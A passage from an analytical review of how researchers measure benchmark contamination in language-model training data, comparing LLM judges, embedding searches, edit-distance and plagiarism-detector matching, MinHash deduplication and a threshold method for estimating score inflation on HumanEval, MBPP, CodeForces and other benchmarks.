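| The Stack | 4 GB | 500,000 | 31 of 164 | 18.9% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 8–18% and names only RedPajama and StarCoderData as examples. But the upper end is the rate for The Stack, truncated to a whole number. StarCoderData's rate is 15.9%, about two points below the 18% a reader might infer from the abstract.

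The samples are small. Four gigabytes is less than a thousandth of The Stack, and 2.4 gigabytes is about 0.3% of StarCoderData's code. Since The Stack's sample alone has matches for 31 items, a search of the whole corpus would probably find many more. If the judge was right about the matches, the rates are better read as minimums for the full corpora than as estimates. The rates are also hard to compare with each other. RedPajama's sample is by far the largest and has the fewest matches, perhaps because it contains less Python, but Yang and colleagues don't describe the mix of languages. They also don't give the search depth for these three corpora. They state $k = 1$ only for CodeAlpaca and for part of FLAN, a collection of instruction data.

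Yang and colleagues call all their matches "rephrased samples", including copies. Their example from The Stack is a HumanEval problem about whether a string is "happy", meaning that any three letters in a row are different. The file reproduces the docstring, the examples and the reference solution almost character for character, and adds comments that mark where the prompt ends and the solution begins. An ordinary string search would find it. The Stack had not been through StarCoder's benchmark filter, so an unknown part of the 18.9% is plain copying.

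The StarCoderData example remained in the data even though Li and colleagues had deleted every file with a complete HumanEval docstring. The HumanEval item asks for a function that tests whether a whole number is a cube. The training text is a debugging exercise built around that item. It repeats the docstring, including the misspelling "ingeger", but adds a remark about side lengths among the examples. That remark probably prevented the exact match that would have removed the file. Below the docstring is a faulty solution, and the reader has to give the line number of the bug.

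The shared misspelling makes copying almost certain. A search for shared 13-grams would also have caught this file, because most of the docstring is unchanged. So the judge was not needed for either of these examples, but it was needed for the RedPajama one, a function that converts numbers between bases.

Outside the code corpora, the same method gave rates from 0.5% to 15.9%. MMLU had matches for 76 of its 14,042 items in the FLAN sample. The maths benchmark MATH had matches for 79 of its 5,000 test items in its own training set, which its creators publish alongside the test. One test problem is to count the three-digit positive integers that are multiples of 11, and a training problem is to count the positive three-digit numbers divisible by 11. The benchmark's creators included the same problem in both sets, so this match did not come from a leak.

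### How well the judge finds rewordings

Yang and colleagues tested their detector against the alternatives on 200 pairs of texts for HumanEval. Half were a benchmark item and a reworded version of it, which a language model had written, and half were random pairs. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

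A perfect detector scores 1, and Yang and colleagues put random guessing at 0.5.

| Detector | Unchanged items | Reworded in Python | Translated into C | Translated into JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 10-grams | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings (CodeLlama) | 0.966 | 0.903 | 0.438 | 0.503 |
| Embeddings (Multi-QA BERT) | 0.985 | 0.938 | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Embeddings and judge | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.980 |

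They ran the same kind of test on three MMLU subjects, using reworded English questions and Chinese translations, and the judge scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Embeddings alone gave inconsistent results. One model missed nearly all the Chinese versions, while a multilingual model detected the translations but scored 0.11 on reworded English questions in US history. Even on unchanged questions, the 10-gram search scored only 0.82 in US history because of false alarms, which can occur when otherwise unrelated multiple-choice questions share a block of answer options, such as four combinations of "true" and "false".

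The comparison favors the judge in two ways. First, the 10-gram scores are zero largely because Yang and colleagues chose rewordings that share no long runs of words with the originals. Rewordings on the web are often less thorough, as the cube example shows. Second, the pairs that should not match were random, so most were probably about quite different things. In a real search, the judge is given only the closest texts in the corpus, many of which are similar to the benchmark item but not equivalent, and the test gives little evidence of how often it would wrongly accept them.

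A later test used pairs found in real training data. For *TRACER*, Di, Huang and Zhang (2026) drew pairs from three coding benchmarks and three post-training datasets, and two of the three researchers gave each pair one of four labels by hand. In the paper's examples, "Return the maximum of a list of integers" and "find the largest number in an array" are labelled functionally identical. If the training task also requires the position of the maximum, the pair is nearly identical. Two tasks that both find the longest string in a list, but only one of which has a rule for ties, are labelled shared logic. All other pairs are labelled unrelated.

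On 540 of these pairs, their own detector reached an F1 of 0.92 when it only had to separate related pairs from unrelated ones. That was at least 42% better than each of three older methods, including Yang and colleagues' judge running on GPT-5. The judge therefore scored no more than about 0.65, compared with 0.97 and above in its original test on code.

Most of that drop may come from different definitions of contamination. Di and colleagues counted shared logic as contamination, and 128 of their 265 related pairs have that label. Yang and colleagues' judge checks for rewordings of the same problem, so it should reject most of those 128. A flawless judge that accepted exactly the 137 identical and nearly identical pairs would have a precision of 100%, a recall of 52% and an F1 of 0.68. The low score could therefore come from a judge that makes very few mistakes under its narrower definition,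 or from a poor one.

### A wider definition and a deeper search

Spiesberger and colleagues ran the largest search for semantic duplicates so far, on the training data of Olmo 3. They embedded a 1% sample of the base model's data, which kept the proportions of the original sources, and all the data that Ai2 used to turn the base model into an assistant. They compared each benchmark item with about 350 million texts.

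They also use a wider definition than Yang and colleagues. A training text counts as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the benchmark item, so the training task may be harder or more general than the item. For instance, the easy version of a CodeForces problem about cutting a birthday cake into triangles matches a training text with the hard version, because a solution to the hard version also solves the easy one.

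Some of the matches are only loosely equivalent. One MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string. In the matching training text, the task is to find the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. Replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second, so the same short algorithm solves both, but a model still has to work out the substitution.

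For CodeForces, the judge's instructions are broader than the stated definition. The judge must decide whether seeing the training problem "could help solve the test problem", and a shared trick or a solution to a significant part of the problem counts as a relation worth recording. In a further prompt for selected matches, the judge is asked about significant insight into a major part of the problem. Help with a major part is less than a full solution, so some of the pairs counted for CodeForces may not meet the definition.

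Spiesberger and colleagues examined up to 100 of the closest texts per item in each of five datasets. They used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and trained two smaller open models on its labels. They found at least one duplicate for each of the 257 problems in the cleaned-up MBPP test set. For CodeForces, they found duplicates for 75.9% of 468 problems, according to the latest version of the paper (an earlier version reported 77.5%).

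Search depth explains much of the CodeForces rate. Checking only the top match would have given a rate of 28.4%. For MBPP, the top match alone already gave about 90%. A deeper search finds more duplicates, but it also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, and one wrong "yes" among hundreds of candidates is enough to mark an item as contaminated.

These rates are for Olmo 3's training data as a whole and would be misleading as rates for its pre-training corpus. MBPP duplicates turned up in all five datasets. CodeForces duplicates were most common in the pre-training sample and in two of the post-training sets, which are far smaller and contain many programming exercises. The search also left out 99% of the pre-training data, so Spiesberger and colleagues think their figures are too low.

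Ettinger and colleagues had decontaminated parts of this data with n-grams, but much contamination remained. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 2,350 of the pairs by how the training text differs from the benchmark item.

| How the training text relates to the item | CodeForces (1,150 pairs) | MBPP (1,200 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
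| Another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Asks for the opposite (complementary) result | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Standard decontamination would remove very few of these pairs. Only texts in the top row share long runs of words with the benchmark item, and Spiesberger and colleagues limit even that row to texts that differ just enough to get past the usual filters. One MBPP match is a single line of Python that sorts a dictionary by value, under a comment in Chinese. It shares almost no words with the English task, and the code calls a different function.

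The bottom row matters more for interpreting the headline rates, because most of the CodeForces pairs and over two-fifths of the MBPP pairs are different problems that use the same algorithm. Under a definition closer to Yang and colleagues', which covers copies, rewordings and translations, only about 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs would count. These shares can't be converted into item rates, because one item can have several pairs. CodeForces has about 355 items with a match and 1,150 pairs, so the 27% could be spread over most of those items or concentrated in a few.

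Matched training text may also lack a correct answer. For MBPP, the judge had instructions to compare the tasks and ignore solutions. One task is to compute the volume of a sphere, and its match in the pre-training sample is a one-line function in C or C++ that multiplies by `(4/3)`. In those languages, dividing the integer 4 by the integer 3 gives 1, so the function returns three-quarters of the true volume.

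A similar thing happens with a CodeForces problem in which Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes. Alice wants to eat as many as possible, and Bob wants to keep her total low. The training text states the problem correctly, but its program picks the higher total for Alice on Bob's turns too. A model could learn the problem and how to approach it from this text, but it would fail the tests if it memorised the program.

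Two other benchmarks gave quite different results. One of them, ZebraLogic, consists of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. Spiesberger and colleagues checked the ten closest training texts for each puzzle and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the benchmark, with solutions. For puzzles with a grid of four by four or larger, the share was 70% or more. The copies were in the dataset for reinforcement learning, the last stage of Olmo 3's post-training, even though Ettinger and colleagues report the model's ZebraLogic score. Ai2 has since fixed this.

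String matching is good at finding exact copies, so these puzzles probably remained in the dataset because nobody had filtered it against ZebraLogic, not because the method fails.

Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries generated from logical plans. Its closest matches had a cosine similarity of only about 0.40, and none of the texts they read was a similar puzzle. This is a useful check on the method because it shows that a deep search of a large corpus does not find duplicates for every benchmark.

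### Leaked item or common exercise

The base-conversion function from RedPajama is the best example of what critics object to. The HumanEval item asks for a function that converts a number to another base below 10. Its reference solution uses a loop to divide repeatedly by the base and collect the remainders. The RedPajama function does the same recursively and has digits for bases up to 16. It has no docstring and none of HumanEval's examples, and its function and variable names share only the word "base" with HumanEval's.

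Repeated division is the standard way to convert a number to another base, and programming courses set this exercise long before OpenAI published HumanEval in 2021. Whoever wrote the RedPajama function had probably never heard of the benchmark. A file date from before 2021 would confirm this, but Yang and colleagues don't give one. Their other matches may also have been written independently of HumanEval, such as a function for Fibonacci numbers and one that adds up the numbers from 1 to $n$.

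Di and colleagues argue that basic tasks are so common in tutorials and textbooks that one can appear in both a benchmark and a training set without any leakage between them. Counting such pairs, they say, inflates the contamination rate, which is then no longer evidence of leakage. Their detector's final filter uses a language model to judge whether either task in a pair is trivial, and drops the pair if so.

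*IronLLM* (2026), the report on a family of small models for robots and similar devices, describes an embedding search with a judge and a human check. Its developers exclude training examples that are related to a benchmark item but were constructed independently. This rule is nearly the opposite of Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, and it is hard to apply because a text rarely shows where its author got the idea.

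*ReMaRL* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to a set of 10,000 coding problems for reinforcement learning. Its developers set aside 156 problems that might overlap with their benchmarks. They identify one with high confidence as a near-duplicate of a HumanEval item, but warn that the rest include common elementary exercises and that the total is not a count of confirmed leaks.

MBPP's rate of 100% probably has more to do with the benchmark than with Olmo 3's data. MBPP's tasks include flattening a nested list, reversing the vowels in a word and finding the volume of a sphere, and people write such functions all the time. Spiesberger and colleagues found between tens and about a hundred duplicates for each MBPP problem, but only a few for each CodeForces problem. Any large corpus with code in it would probably have a rate close to 100% on MBPP.

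Those who count these matches reply that a model can learn the same things from a text wherever it came from. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that many duplicates may have arisen independently of the benchmark. They are concerned that people take a high score as a sign that a model can reason about unfamiliar problems, which the score does not show if the model was trained on some form of every test problem, whether or not anyone leaked the test.

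This seems right as an argument about what a score means, but the distinction is still useful. A developer can deal with a leak by deleting the files, whereas deleting every program that converts number bases would damage a code corpus for no good reason. Common exercises are also in every large collection of code, so they probably raise the scores of all models trained on one. A leaked test set in one developer's data can give that developer's model an advantage over the others.

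Filtering out trivial tasks can also exclude real leaks. Di and colleagues drop a pair if either task is trivial, whatever its label, so they would exclude a word-for-word copy of an easy MBPP problem, with its function name and test cases, along with the textbook exercises. Such details are better evidence of a leak than the difficulty of the task. The misspelt docstring in StarCoderData shows that its author had HumanEval's text, even though testing for a cube is an elementary exercise.

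The CodeForces matches are harder to dismiss as stock exercises. CodeForces problems have invented stories and precise input limits, and some of the matches keep both. The training version of the cake-eating game has the same two players, rules, and maximum of 500 test cases and 5,000 cakes, in slightly different words. It reads like a language model's rewrite of the original. Spiesberger and colleagues also found that a problem's difficulty has little effect on whether it has a duplicate. If the matches were mostly stock exercises, easy problems should have had many more of them than hard ones. However, about 63% of the CodeForces pairs are different problems that use the same algorithm, and for those, a common technique is as likely an explanation as a leak.

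Yang and colleagues leave open how to treat pairs that fall between rewordings and common exercises. One GSM8K test question gives Emil's age now, says that when he turns 24 he will be half as old as his father and twice as old as his brother, and asks for the sum of the father's and brother's ages today. A question in the benchmark's own training set is the same except that it is about Diane, Alex and Allison, and Diane turns 30. The answers differ, but a model can reuse the steps it saw in training. Xin's reviewers labeled such pairs "changed instance", and Xin counts them as false alarms. Under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, the pair would be a duplicate.

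## Searching code corpora for programs that match the benchmark's solutions

Programs are easier to compare than questions, because a parser can confirm without a language model that a program still does the same thing after someone renames every variable, changes the indentation and deletes the comments. A string search would miss the altered copy. A similarity score for whole files would probably miss it too, because a file on GitHub can hold dozens of functions, while the reference solution to a HumanEval or MBPP problem is usually one short function.

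Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, designed a search that deals with both problems. They searched for the reference solutions and ignored the task descriptions, the reverse of what Xu and colleagues did with their web corpora. They reasoned that a model is given the description but has to generate the program. The prompt usually includes the function's name and parameters, so a model that has memorised the function can complete it from those details.

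### Edit distance, then a plagiarism detector

The first stage compares the reference solution with every stretch of the same length in each file, moving forward one character at a time. Riddell and colleagues measure each comparison by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Turning `x + y` into `a + b`, for example, takes two substitutions. They scale the distance by the lengths of the two texts to get a similarity score from 0 to 100, where 100 means identical.

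Searching StarCoderData's Python files for MBPP's solutions alone takes an estimated 520,000 processor hours, or 59 years on a single core. Comparing syntax at that scale would take even longer, so the second stage compares syntax only for the 500 best-scoring stretches of code for each benchmark item. By the 500th candidate, the score was below 72 for 95% of MBPP items, and the programs no longer looked related to the solution.

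The second stage uses Dolos, a tool from Ghent University that teachers use to find plagiarism in programming homework. *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos* (Maertens, Van Neyghem et al., 2024) describes how it works. Dolos parses each program into a syntax tree, which records the program's structure, such as a condition inside a loop inside a function. It then masks variable and function names, string contents, and comments, because students often change these to disguise a copy. It converts the masked tree into a sequence of tokens and turns each run of *k* consecutive tokens into a number called a fingerprint. To save memory, it keeps roughly one fingerprint, always the lowest, from each window of consecutive fingerprints. Two programs are similar if they share many fingerprints, so moving blocks of code around makes little difference.

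The final score for a program $p$ from the corpus and a reference solution $p^*$ is the higher of the two:

$$S(p, p^*) = \max\big(S_{\text{surface}}(p, p^*),\; S_{\text{semantic}}(p, p^*)\big)$$

Riddell and colleagues give an example in which only edit distance detects the match. The MBPP task is to find the smallest number of squares that add up to a given number. StarCoderData contains almost the same recursive function as the benchmark's solution, but with every line of the body commented out. Dolos ignores comments, so it has almost nothing to compare and gives a score of 0. The edit distance is small, so the surface score is 91.

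In their other example, the task is to check whether all the numbers in a list are different. The reference solution compares the list's length with its length after removing duplicates. The matching function in StarCoderData makes the same comparison, but it is called `is_simple`, works on a graph, and returns 1.0 or 0.0 instead of true or false. The different names lower the surface score to 79, while Dolos, which masks names, gives 93.

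Because Dolos runs second, it only compares programs whose characters already resemble the solution's. The `is_simple` function passed the first stage with a score of 79, but the same function with long, descriptive variable names might have scored too low to make the first 500. So the search is good at finding lightly edited copies and short functions with the same structure, but much weaker at finding thorough rewrites.

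### Perfect matches in the Pile and StarCoderData

Riddell and colleagues searched the GitHub part of the Pile, about 95 gigabytes in many programming languages, and 60 gigabytes of Python from StarCoderData. They treat a benchmark item as seen in training if its best match scores 100. The table also shows the item rate with a lower cut-off.

| Benchmark | Corpus | Score of 100 | Above 90 | Above 80 |
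|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | StarCoderData | 18.9% | 39.6% | 63.4% |
| HumanEval | The Pile | 12.2% | 15.9% | 29.9% |
| MBPP | StarCoderData | 20.8% | 32.2% | 50.8% |
| MBPP | The Pile | 3.6% | 6.9% | 11.4% |

In the first version of the paper, Riddell and colleagues called the second corpus The Stack. The conference version has the same rates but names StarCoderData, which fits better, since both versions mention that the corpus had already been through a filter for these two benchmarks. (Yang and colleagues' 18.9% for The Stack is a separate result from a different method.)

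The number of HumanEval items with a match in StarCoderData more than triples, from 31 at the strictest cut-off to 104 at the loosest. Examples in the paper's appendix show roughly what the edit-distance scores mean. For an MBPP task about whether two lists have an element in common, a match scoring 92 is the same function under another name. A match scoring 81 is a commented-out fragment that is recognisably related but lacks a loop. A match scoring 70 is a method that counts ingredients. A rate based on matches above 80 therefore includes a lot of code that people would not call a copy.

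The Pile's rates show that this method can find matches without any leakage, which the paper does not discuss. The Pile is older than both benchmarks, so none of its matches can be leaked benchmark items. At most, the benchmark's authors and the programmers on GitHub drew on the same older source. Even so, 20 of the 164 HumanEval items (12.2%) have a perfect match in the Pile.

Sixteen of those 20 items also have a perfect match in StarCoderData, so about half of the 31 HumanEval items that match there had an equally good match before HumanEval existed. The other 15 could be leaks, or they could be further common functions that turned up because StarCoderData contains more Python. The search doesn't distinguish these cases because it leaves out the task description, where a real leak would be easiest to recognise.

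### Perfect scores for different programs

Some of the perfect matches are false positives, as Riddell and colleagues acknowledge. They print an example match for every item with at least ten perfect matches. The following are some of the worst examples, all from StarCoderData.

| Benchmark task | Reference solution | Program with a score of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Count the positive numbers in a list (MBPP) | counts numbers that are zero or more | counts numbers that are zero or less |
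| Find the last digit of a number (MBPP) | `n % 10` | `b << 1`, which doubles a number |
| Count the true values in a list (MBPP) | `sum(lst)` | the start of a function called `mean` |
| Count the 7s in certain multiples of 11 and 13 (HumanEval) | a loop that collects the multiples, then counts digits | the children's counting game FizzBuzz |
| List the first terms of a "Tribonacci" sequence (HumanEval) | a loop with different rules for odd and even terms | marks each number in a list as even or odd |

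The first two errors suggest that Dolos treats operators such as `>=` and `<=`, or `%` and `<<`, as the same token. In the third, the window is only as long as the reference solution, so it probably cut the matching line off just before the division that turns a sum into a mean. The HumanEval examples are harder to explain because the programs' structures aren't quite the same. Perhaps these short fragments gave Dolos so few fingerprints to compare that all of them happened to match.

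These are not serious faults in a tool for teachers. Dolos compares students' answers to the same assignment, so two programs with the same structure also do the same job, and the only question is whether one student copied. Maertens and colleagues also expect a teacher to look at each suspicious pair before accusing anyone. But in a corpus search, the two programs may be unrelated, and a score of 100 counts as a match without anyone checking them.

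The printed matches are much worse for HumanEval than for MBPP. In StarCoderData, 17 MBPP items have ten or more perfect matches, and the printed program does what the reference solution does for 13 of them. HumanEval has 18 such items. The printed program does the same job as the reference solution for five of them, such as adding two numbers or returning the length of a string. It comes close for two more and does something else for the remaining 11. One reason may be that the search used only the body of each HumanEval function, without the line that names it and lists its parameters, which leaves less structure to compare.

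If those 11 items have no better match, HumanEval's rate in StarCoderData drops from 18.9% to 12.2%. Each may have one, because each has at least nine other perfect matches that the appendix doesn't show. Still, the published rates are hard to accept as minimums, which is how Riddell and colleagues present them.

The search does miss real matches, which is the argument for treating the measured rate as a minimum. It uses one reference solution per task, although most tasks have several good solutions. For example, a loop and a recursive function can both add up a list, but their syntax trees are quite different. The search also covers only the Python in StarCoderData, so a Java version of the same function doesn't count. But false matches raise the measured rate, and nobody has measured which effect is larger on these corpora.

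The closest to such a measurement comes from the 540 hand-labelled pairs that Di and colleagues drew from post-training data. They ran an adapted version of Riddell and colleagues' method on these pairs, with a similarity threshold of 0.65 that they had tuned on other pairs. The adapted method had 76% precision and 57% recall, though the recall partly reflects Di and colleagues' broad definition of a related pair.

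Yang and colleagues' judge showed the opposite pattern on the same pairs, with a precision of 100% but a recall of 17%. That recall means it found about 45 matches, far fewer than the 137 pairs that the annotators had labelled identical or nearly identical, so its narrower definition of a match can't be the only reason for its low recall.

Di and colleagues also object to comparing solutions when the aim is to compare tasks, because the same task can have correct solutions that look nothing alike. The converse matters just as much for very short programs, since different tasks can have the same solution. The reference solution to one HumanEval problem, about two fleets of cars that drive towards each other on an endless road, is `n**2`. Every program that squares a number called `n` is a perfect match, but none of them would help a model work out that the number of collisions is *n* squared.

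### Accuracy on matched items

Riddell and colleagues then compared how well models did on items with and without a perfect match. They used StarCoderBase, which BigCode trained on StarCoderData and later trained on more Python to make StarCoder, and two model families trained on the Pile, Pythia and CodeGen-NL. All are base models with no later training on instructions or human feedback, so they learnt everything from these corpora.

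The raw differences are large. The largest StarCoderBase model, with 15.5 billion parameters, solved 71.2% of the MBPP items with a perfect match in StarCoderData and 33.8% of the rest. For HumanEval, the figures were 64.5% and 22.6%. When Riddell and colleagues ranked the MBPP items by the average score of their ten best matches, the model solved 72% of the top tenth and 22% of the bottom tenth.

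A task whose solution appears in many places on GitHub is likely to be simple, so a model would do better on it whether or not it had memorised the solution. Riddell and colleagues tested this explanation with CodeGen-NL, which had not trained on StarCoderData. If the matched tasks are simply easier, CodeGen-NL should do better on them too.

| Benchmark | Model | Match in StarCoderData | No match in StarCoderData | Match in the Pile | No match in the Pile |
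|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | StarCoderBase-15.5B | 71.2% | 33.8% | 55.6% | 41.1% |
| MBPP | CodeGen-NL-16B | 11.5% | 21.7% | 50.0% | 18.5% |
| HumanEval | StarCoderBase-15.5B | 64.5% | 22.6% | 80.0% | 23.6% |
| HumanEval | CodeGen-NL-16B | 48.4% | 6.8% | 60.0% | 8.3% |

CodeGen-NL solved 19.6% of MBPP overall but only 11.5% of the 104 items whose solutions match programs in StarCoderData. These items were, if anything, harder than average for a model that hadn't seen their solutions, so StarCoderBase's 71.2% on them is good evidence that its training data helped. CodeGen-NL also did far better than usual on the items whose solutions match programs in its own training data, though there are only 18 of them.

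The item lists behind this check are slightly inconsistent. According to the paper, only two MBPP items have a perfect match in both corpora, but the appendix lists three with at least ten perfect matches in each corpus: finding the smallest number in a list, counting true values, and finding the "closest smaller number" to *n*. A single misplaced item would hardly change the result, but a larger mix-up between the lists could.

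HumanEval fails the same check. CodeGen-NL solved 15 of the 31 items that match in StarCoderData and only 9 of the other 133, despite never having trained on that corpus. This is partly because 16 of the 31 also match in the Pile, so CodeGen-NL had trained on code like their solutions too. But that overlap can't explain the whole gap. CodeGen-NL solved 12 Pile-matched items in total, so at least 3 of the 15 StarCoderData matches it solved aren't in the Pile. It therefore solved at least 20% of the 15 items that match only in StarCoderData, compared with at most 7% of the items that match in neither corpus.

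These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that HumanEval items with a perfect match are easier to begin with. StarCoderBase's results also suggest this: it did better on the items that match in the Pile (80.0%) than on those that match in its own training data (64.5%). Riddell and colleagues conclude that the link between matches and accuracy is independent of difficulty, but their figures support this for MBPP and not for HumanEval.

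StarCoderBase solved 20 of the 31 HumanEval items with a perfect match. Its published accuracies at each cut-off imply that it also solved about 15 of the 34 items whose best match scored above 90 but wasn't perfect, only 3 of the 39 with a best match between 80 and 90, and 12 of the 60 with no match above 80. Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 80 raises HumanEval's rate from 39.6% to 63.4%, but the added matches don't seem to have helped the model. The pattern is less sharp on MBPP, where the model solved roughly 40% of the items in both middle groups and 30% in the lowest.

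Even many close matches don't guarantee a correct answer. One MBPP task is to add up *n*, *n* − 2, *n* − 4 and so on for as long as the terms are positive. StarCoderData contains the reference solution at least ten times, down to the function name `sum_series`, but StarCoderBase wrote a loop that adds up all the whole numbers below *n*. Riddell and colleagues put this down to the task description being harder to understand than the program is to write. This also weakens their case for searching only for solutions, because a model that has memorised a program can still fail to match it to the description.

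The paper also suggests that contamination may account for much of the difference between models. StarCoderBase leads Pythia by 23.8 percentage points on MBPP. Removing every item with a match score above 80 shrinks the lead to 13.9 points, though the order of the models stays the same. But the removed items differ by model, according to each one's training corpus, so StarCoderBase's new score covers about half the benchmark and Pythia's covers nearly nine-tenths. If the items removed only for StarCoderBase differ in difficulty from the rest, part of the change is not due to memorization.

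*Quantifying Memorization Advantage in Code LLMs* uses a different kind of test, comparing how eight open models handle inputs they have probably seen in training and new inputs. StarCoder again stood out, with a much larger difference on certain benchmarks than models such as QwenCoder.

### 83 benchmarks, checked by people

In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) searched StarCoder's training data for a much wider set of benchmarks and had people confirm every match. The 83 benchmarks cover writing short functions, repairing bugs, resolving GitHub issues, reviewing code and finding security holes, in Python, Java and C or C++. The team compared each benchmark item with every training file in the same language, for a total of 46 million files and about 1.7 trillion pairs.

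To make this possible they used MinHash, a technique that developers normally use to remove near-duplicate files from a corpus. It estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts, which in this case is the number of distinct two-token runs that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The method hashes every two-token sequence in a text and keeps only the smallest value. The probability that two texts have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity, so a short list of these values can represent a whole file. A second step sorts the lists into groups and fully compares only texts that share at least one group. Zhou and colleagues flagged pairs with a similarity above 0.7.

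Eight people with at least four years of programming experience then reviewed the flagged pairs. Two of them checked each pair, and a third settled disagreements. They counted a pair as a duplicate if the programs were identical, or if they had the same function but differed in names or small edits. They confirmed 1,950 of the 6,691 flagged pairs (29%). The automatic search had flagged 1,330 pairs for one Java code review benchmark, and none were real duplicates.

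| Benchmark | Task | Items | Confirmed duplicates | Item rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | fix a one-line bug in a classic algorithm | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| BigCloneBench | decide whether two Java programs do the same thing | 912 | 508 | 55.7% |
| BugsInPy | repair bugs from real Python projects | 501 | 55 | 11.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | resolve issues from GitHub projects | 500 | 53 | 10.6% |
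| HumanEval | write a function | 164 | 3 | 1.8% |
| MBPP | write a function | 974 | 4 | 0.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (code generation) | solve contest problems | 511 | 0 | 0% |

The average share of items with duplicates in the training data was 4.8% for the Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. These averages weight every benchmark equally, regardless of size, so a few extreme cases dominate them. The Python average falls to 2.0% without QuixBugs, which has 40 items, and the Java average falls to 0.7% without BigCloneBench. Across all the Python benchmarks, people confirmed duplicates for 606 of about 46,000 items, or 1.3%.

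The extreme cases have simple causes. Someone had put a copy of QuixBugs on GitHub under its own name, and it ended up in the training data. Zhou and colleagues recommend filtering out repositories named after a benchmark, which would have removed this copy. Almost all of BigCloneBench's matches come from a single repository, a copy of the search engine Elasticsearch, which was probably also a source for the benchmark. SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub issues, and StarCoder's training data also includes GitHub issues. Several other benchmarks with high rates borrow problems from LeetCode, a site for practising job interview questions, and programmers often publish their solutions.

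The rate for HumanEval is a tenth of Riddell and colleagues' 18.9%, although both searched the training data of the same model. This is probably because Zhou and colleagues compared benchmark items with whole files. Suppose a solution with 50 distinct two-token runs is copied exactly into a file with 500. The Jaccard similarity is then 50 divided by 500, or 0.1, far below the threshold of 0.7. To reach the threshold, the whole file could have no more than 71 distinct runs. The human check, which removes false matches, doesn't explain the difference, because the automatic search had flagged only three HumanEval pairs.

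So the search finds a copied function only if it makes up most of its file. This may partly explain why QuixBugs and the LeetCode benchmarks rank so high, since people tend to store such exercises one to a file. The search would miss a HumanEval solution in the middle of a long script. The confirmed matches are a more trustworthy minimum than Riddell and colleagues' perfect scores, but a rate of zero from this search is weak evidence that a benchmark is clean.

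One of the most prominent contamination rates appears to be a mistake. Zhou and colleagues report 10.8% for APPS and count it among the most affected benchmarks, but they confirmed duplicates for only 108 of its 10,000 problems, which is 1.1%.

They also used APPS to test the effect of leakage on scores. A 7-billion-parameter version of StarCoder solved 4.4% of the leaked test problems on a single attempt and 0.9% of the others, a ratio of 4.9. With three attempts per problem, it solved 13.3% and 2.2%. The percentages for the leaked problems are consistent with the model solving six out of 45, each on one attempt out of three, and six is a small number to base a ratio on. Zhou and colleagues also had no equivalent of the CodeGen-NL check, and APPS ranges from one-line exercises to competition problems, so the leaked problems may have been easier.

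## Counting only the overlap that raises scores

Riddell and colleagues found many more HumanEval matches in StarCoderData when they lowered the similarity cut-off, but the extra matches don't seem to have helped StarCoderBase. Those matches hardly matter if the concern is that contamination inflates scores. Researchers with this concern try several matching rules and thresholds on the same benchmark and keep whichever one flags items that a model answers better than the rest.

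*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for this approach, known as ConTAM (Contamination Threshold Analysis Method). Developers had often reported a large overlap between a benchmark and their training data but little or no effect on scores. Singh and colleagues blame the matching rules. Loose rules dilute the effect by flagging many items that gave the model no advantage, and strict rules leave contaminated items in the set labelled clean.

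### Estimated performance gain

Each matching rule gives every benchmark item a contamination score between 0 and 1, and a threshold $t$ then divides the items into flagged and clean. The estimated performance gain (EPG) is the model's accuracy on the whole benchmark minus its accuracy on the clean items:

$$\text{EPG}(t) = A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{clean}}(t)$$

If the rule flags a share $p$ of the items, this is the same as

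$$\text{EPG}(t) = p \, \big(A_{\text{flagged}}(t) - A_{\text{clean}}(t)\big)$$

So the gain is large only if the rule flags many items and the model does much better on those items than on the rest. The gain also can't exceed the model's overall score, so a weak model can have only a small gain on a hard benchmark.

When few items remain clean, their accuracy is a noisy figure, and a large gain may be luck. Singh and colleagues therefore divide the gain by a standard error and choose the threshold with the largest result:

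$$z(t) = \frac{\text{EPG}(t)}{\sigma / \sqrt{N(t)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the item scores on the full benchmark and $N(t)$ is the number of clean items. In the following invented example, the benchmark has 1,000 items and the model answers 60% of them correctly, so $\sigma$ is 0.49.

| Threshold | Items flagged | Accuracy, flagged | Accuracy, clean | EPG (points) | Standard error | z |
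|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 78.0% | 58.0% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 70.5% | 53.0% | 7.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 700 | 63.0% | 53.0% | 7.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

The threshold of 0.1 has the largest z-score, so the result would be a contamination rate of 40% and a gain of 7 points. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 flags another 300 items, and the model gets 68% of those right. Lowering it to 0 flags 300 more, but the model gets only 53% of them right, the same as on the items still counted as clean. The gain stays at 7 points while the standard error grows, so the z-score is smaller than at 0.1.

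### Four ways to score the overlap

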